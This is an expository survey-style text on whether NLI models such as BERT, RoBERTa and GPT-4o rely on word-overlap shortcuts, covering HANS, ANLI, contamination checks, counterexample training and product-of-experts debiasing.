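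From BERT-base to BERT-large, perplexity fell from 2.5 to 2.4 on the probable sentences and from 11.2 to 9.5 on the improbable ones. RoBERTa's perplexity on the improbable sentences fell further, from 14.1 for the base model to 9.4 for the large one. The larger models thus improved most on unusual text, before any training on entailment.

This evidence is indirect because an unusual Wikipedia sentence is rare in a different way from an MNLI pair that breaks the overlap rule. The experiment also does not test whether predicting unusual text better makes a model better at learning the exceptions.

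### Language models that only see a prompt

A prompted language model does not learn the entailment labels from MNLI, so it should be less likely to adopt that dataset's shortcuts. Min, Yang and Wein (2025) compared a fine-tuned model with a prompted one in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*. BERT-base, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 52% on all of HANS and predicted entailment for 94.7% of the pairs. GPT-4o, prompted without worked examples, scored 82%.

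GPT-4o's accuracy is not reported separately for the two labels, but we can work out a lower limit for its accuracy on non-entailments. Half of the HANS pairs are entailments. Even if GPT-4o got all of those right, it must have rejected at least 64% of the hypotheses that do not follow. BERT rejected between 4% and 16% of them in the original study, depending on the heuristic.

They also gave GPT-4o a graph of each sentence's meaning, called an Abstract Meaning Representation. The graph records who does what to whom, which a word-matching system ignores.

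| Input to GPT-4o | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| sentences | 91% | 82% |
| sentences and graphs | 75% | 87% |
| graphs only | 68% | 70% |

The graphs raised the HANS score by five points and lowered the MNLI score by 16. Min, Yang and Wein attribute both changes to a stronger tendency to answer "non-entailment". The software that draws the graphs often produces quite different ones for two sentences with the same meaning, and these differences led GPT-4o to reject the hypothesis. "Non-entailment" is often the correct answer on HANS, so a higher score there can come from a new bias in the opposite direction, as it did for some of the constructions on which McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT.

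Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested six models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, with 7 to 405 billion parameters, that had not been trained to follow instructions. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on HANS, SNLI, MNLI and ANLI. Adding one example improved their scores sharply, and the gains levelled off at about ten examples. Larger models generally did better.

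They also trained two models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. The larger model passed a fine-tuned BERT's score on ANLI after about 500 billion tokens. The smaller one never rose above chance on HANS, MNLI or SNLI. Because both models trained on the same amount of text, this comparison isolates the effect of size better than most. But a model at chance on MNLI has not learned the task, so its failure on HANS is no evidence that it relied on shared words.

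### ANLI: examples written against a model

Unlike HANS, which tests for three known rules, ANLI tests for any errors its writers could find. In each of its three rounds, a writer received a premise and a target label and wrote a hypothesis that might mislead a model. If the model got it wrong, one or more other people checked the label. Later rounds used stronger models trained on examples from the earlier rounds, so the writers had to look for new weaknesses. The third round also used more varied premises.

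None of the six models that Madaan and colleagues tested exceeded 70% on the third round of ANLI, although the larger ones far outperformed fine-tuned BERT. ANLI scores have since risen, and the two best models in the 2026 study by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis averaged more than 75% over the three rounds. Those averages include the two easier rounds, so they do not show how far models have improved on the third.

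Errors on ANLI are weak evidence that a model relies on shared words. The examples have in common only that they fooled some model, which may have missed a number, a piece of background knowledge or a chain of reasoning, so a model that doesn't use the overlap heuristic could still do badly.

### Had the models seen the tests before?

HANS and ANLI have been public for years, so a high score might come from memory. Madaan and colleagues looked for copies in the training text of their own two models. They gave each test item a contamination score, the share of its tokens that belong to an eight-token string found in that text. They then calculated

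estimated gain = (accuracy on all items) − (accuracy on uncontaminated items)

For example, if a model scored 80% on the whole test but 74% on the items it had not seen, the estimated gain would be six points. Madaan and colleagues found virtually no gain on any of the tests. Very little of HANS appeared in the text, but nearly every ANLI item shared at least one string with it, probably because ANLI's premises come from public sources. At the strictest threshold, this left too few clean ANLI items for a reliable comparison.

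The check offers limited reassurance for HANS. The 8-billion-parameter model scored no better than chance there, so there was no inflated score to detect. Eight tokens is also about the length of a whole HANS sentence, so the search would miss sentences that use the same template with different nouns. The check also covers only the researchers' own models, but the scores people cite come from the released Llama and Mistral models, which were trained on different text.

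### Changing what the training data reward

If the training data cause the heuristic, adding counterexamples should weaken it even if the model stays the same size. Min and colleagues found this effect in 2020 when they added pairs with swapped subjects and objects to BERT's training data. A few hundred pairs were enough to correct BERT's errors on that construction in HANS, but with 101 pairs its accuracy on the construction was only 53%.

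The choice of training sentences mattered more than their resemblance to the test sentences. Training on sentences with swapped subjects and objects helped only a little with HANS passives, but training on passives helped even less and left accuracy at 1%. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may have learned to use word order only when a word like "by" is present.

The swaps helped less with the subsequence heuristic, except on pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", where the first sentence does not entail the second. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 2% to 50%. The training also made BERT worse at pairs for which the overlap heuristic gives the correct answer, which offset part of the gain.

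Training data can also strengthen the heuristic. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) expected this when one language model writes another's training examples. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B on MNLI to classify sentence pairs and a second copy to write new pairs, then trained the classifier further on up to 73,080 of the new pairs.

Full word overlap was more common in the written data, where the premise contained every word of the hypothesis in 3.9% of entailed pairs, compared with 1.6% in MNLI. But the share of full-overlap pairs labelled entailment was similar, at about 90% in MNLI and 92% in the written data. Training on the written data did not consistently lower accuracy on HANS, although further training on original MNLI pairs usually raised it more or lowered it less.

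Zhang and Pavlick also built a deliberately biased set from the written pairs, in which every entailed pair had full overlap and no neutral or contradictory pair did. Training on this set pushed accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS towards zero. A model with 7 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as BERT-large, can therefore still learn the heuristic if overlap predicts entailment consistently enough in its training data.

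### Product of experts: letting another model learn the shortcut

Debiasing methods try to remove a shortcut without collecting new examples. In the product-of-experts method, a deliberately shallow bias model sees only the shortcut, such as whether the two texts share more than half their words. The main model, such as BERT, sees the texts themselves. If b(y) and m(y) are the probabilities that the bias model and the main model give to label y, the standard form of the method combines them as

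p(y) = b(y) × m(y) / Σₖ b(k) × m(k)

where the sum runs over all the labels k. Training adjusts the main model to minimise the loss −log p(y), where y is now the correct label. The strength of the push towards the correct label is 1 − p(y), so it is weak when the combined prediction is already right.

Suppose a premise and hypothesis share many words. The bias model gives entailment a probability of 0.90 and each of the other two labels 0.05, while the main model gives each label 1/3.

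| Correct label | p(correct label) | Push with the bias model | Push in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| neutral | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs whose labels word overlap doesn't predict. After training, the researchers use the main model without the bias model.

Someone still has to know which shortcut to give the bias model. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the search for shortcuts. They had GPT-4o propose surface patterns as short programs, kept those that were statistically linked to a label in MNLI, and edited example pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. If the model's probability for the linked label fell, they concluded that the model had been using the pattern.

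BERT-base used nine of the ten selected patterns, and RoBERTa-base used six. Both used all three patterns that involve overlap. One of these is sharing more than half the words, and removing it lowered the probability of entailment by about 13 points on average. These effects are upper limits, because one edit often removed several patterns. In a manual check of 50 edited entailment pairs, 45 clearly kept their original label.

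They then used the patterns to debias both models. The table gives accuracy on HANS pairs that are not entailments, averaged over three training runs, with the spread between runs (one standard deviation) for the overlap pairs:

| Model | Training | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | All of HANS, both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | ordinary | 9.5% (± 9.8) | 1.4% | 5.3% | 52.4% |
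| BERT-base | product of experts | 54.3% (± 18.9) | 15.3% | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | ordinary | 80.5% (± 5.5) | 30.2% | 40.7% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | product of experts | 88.4% (± 2.9) | 36.4% | 52.0% | 78.0% |

Product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on the overlap pairs from 9.5% to 54.3%. The spread of about 19 points means that accuracy can differ greatly between training runs, and three runs are few for estimating such an unstable average. Accuracy rose much less on the subsequence pairs, the hardest of the three groups. Judging by the scores, BERT still got about 95% of the entailed pairs right, so the gain doesn't come from rejecting everything.

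RoBERTa with ordinary training did better on all three groups than BERT with debiasing, so better pretraining helped more. The benefits of debiasing also did not extend to other kinds of difficult examples. Models trained with product of experts scored below 32% in every round of ANLI, where guessing gives 33%. The scores are low partly because people wrote ANLI's examples to fool models, but they also show that removing a few known shortcuts left many other weaknesses in place.

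### Is the cause the data or the model?

The two explanations are easiest to separate when researchers change one factor and hold the other fixed. When Min and colleagues changed about 0.1% of BERT's training data but not the model, most of its errors on subject-object swaps disappeared. Zhang and Pavlick's biased set had the reverse effect on a larger model. Both results favour the data explanation. Bandel and colleagues kept the MNLI data fixed and changed the model. RoBERTa-large learned from the few counterexamples in the data, which smaller models had largely failed to do. That result favours the explanation based on capacity and prior knowledge, as does BERT's continued failure on passives after the added training.

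Reliance on shared words depends on both the training data and pretraining. Matching words often gives the right answer on MNLI, and what a model learned in pretraining affects how many examples where this fails it needs before it stops relying on it. This would explain why debiasing helped BERT much more than RoBERTa, which had already learned more from those examples.

The large difference in accuracy between GPT-4o and fine-tuned BERT on HANS does not show whether model size or training is responsible, because the two models differ in size, pretraining text and exposure to MNLI's labels. A better test would be to score one language model on HANS with a prompt, fine-tune it on MNLI and score it again. If its accuracy on the non-entailed pairs fell, MNLI would be the cause.

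*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) seems to offer broader support for the capacity explanation. The researchers gave nine open models questions from six datasets, presenting each question in 24 ways, for example with paraphrased wording or added random characters. They counted an item as robust only if all 24 answers agreed. Average performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On IMDB reviews, where the models were 95% to 97% accurate, 81% to 94% of items were robust. If errors were random, a model with 96% accuracy would get all 24 versions right on only 0.96²⁴ ≈ 38% of items.

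But every change in that study preserved the correct answer, so it tested for oversensitivity. A model that answers "entailment" to every HANS pair is perfectly consistent. Mastering a task may well make a model's answers more stable, but that stability doesn't show whether the model can detect a small change that reverses the meaning.

### What high scores on public tests leave open

A model can pass HANS because it uses the grammar, because it tends to predict "non-entailment" when two sentences share most of their words, or because its developers trained it on sentences like those in HANS. The overall score does not distinguish between these explanations. Separate scores for the two labels would reveal the second, and testing on newly written examples helps to rule out the third.

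Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, wrote 200 new pairs from one template. For example, "The girl who greets the dog laughs" entails "The girl laughs" but not "The dog laughs", even though the words "the dog laughs" appear consecutively in the premise. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned for entailment got 65.5% of the pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. The template resembles some in HANS, so the low score is hard to attribute to an unfamiliar kind of sentence.

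GPT-4o reached 85.0% on the same pairs when it judged each hypothesis from a picture of the premise, drawn by an image generator. It was not given the premise's text, so it could not match words between the premise and the hypothesis. Of the 30 errors, 25 came from faulty pictures, such as one in which both the girl and the dog laugh. Ignatev and colleagues did not run GPT-4o on the text of these pairs, so we don't know whether the pictures helped. On a harder selection of SNLI pairs, GPT-4o did better with the text (85.6%) than with pictures (74.7%).

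Accuracy can also depend on overlap when a model doesn't use the heuristic. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri tested Qwen2.5-72B on five entailment datasets that contain metaphors, and on versions in which another language model had rewritten the metaphorical sentences literally. The rewritten texts shared fewer words, and accuracy fell on all five datasets, in one case from 95.4% to 88.6%. The researchers conclude that surface features such as overlap affect the model's performance more than whether the text is metaphorical.

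Some of the rewrites changed the correct label, which accounts for part of the loss. One of the examples also conflicts with the heuristic. The premise "And they felt it rising, rising" does not entail that they felt the carpet rising. Qwen got this right with the original premise, when the two sentences differed only in "it" and "the carpet", but wrongly predicted entailment when a rewrite made the premise less similar. A system that matched words would have made the error on the original. The close wording may have helped Qwen by making the one important difference easy to find.
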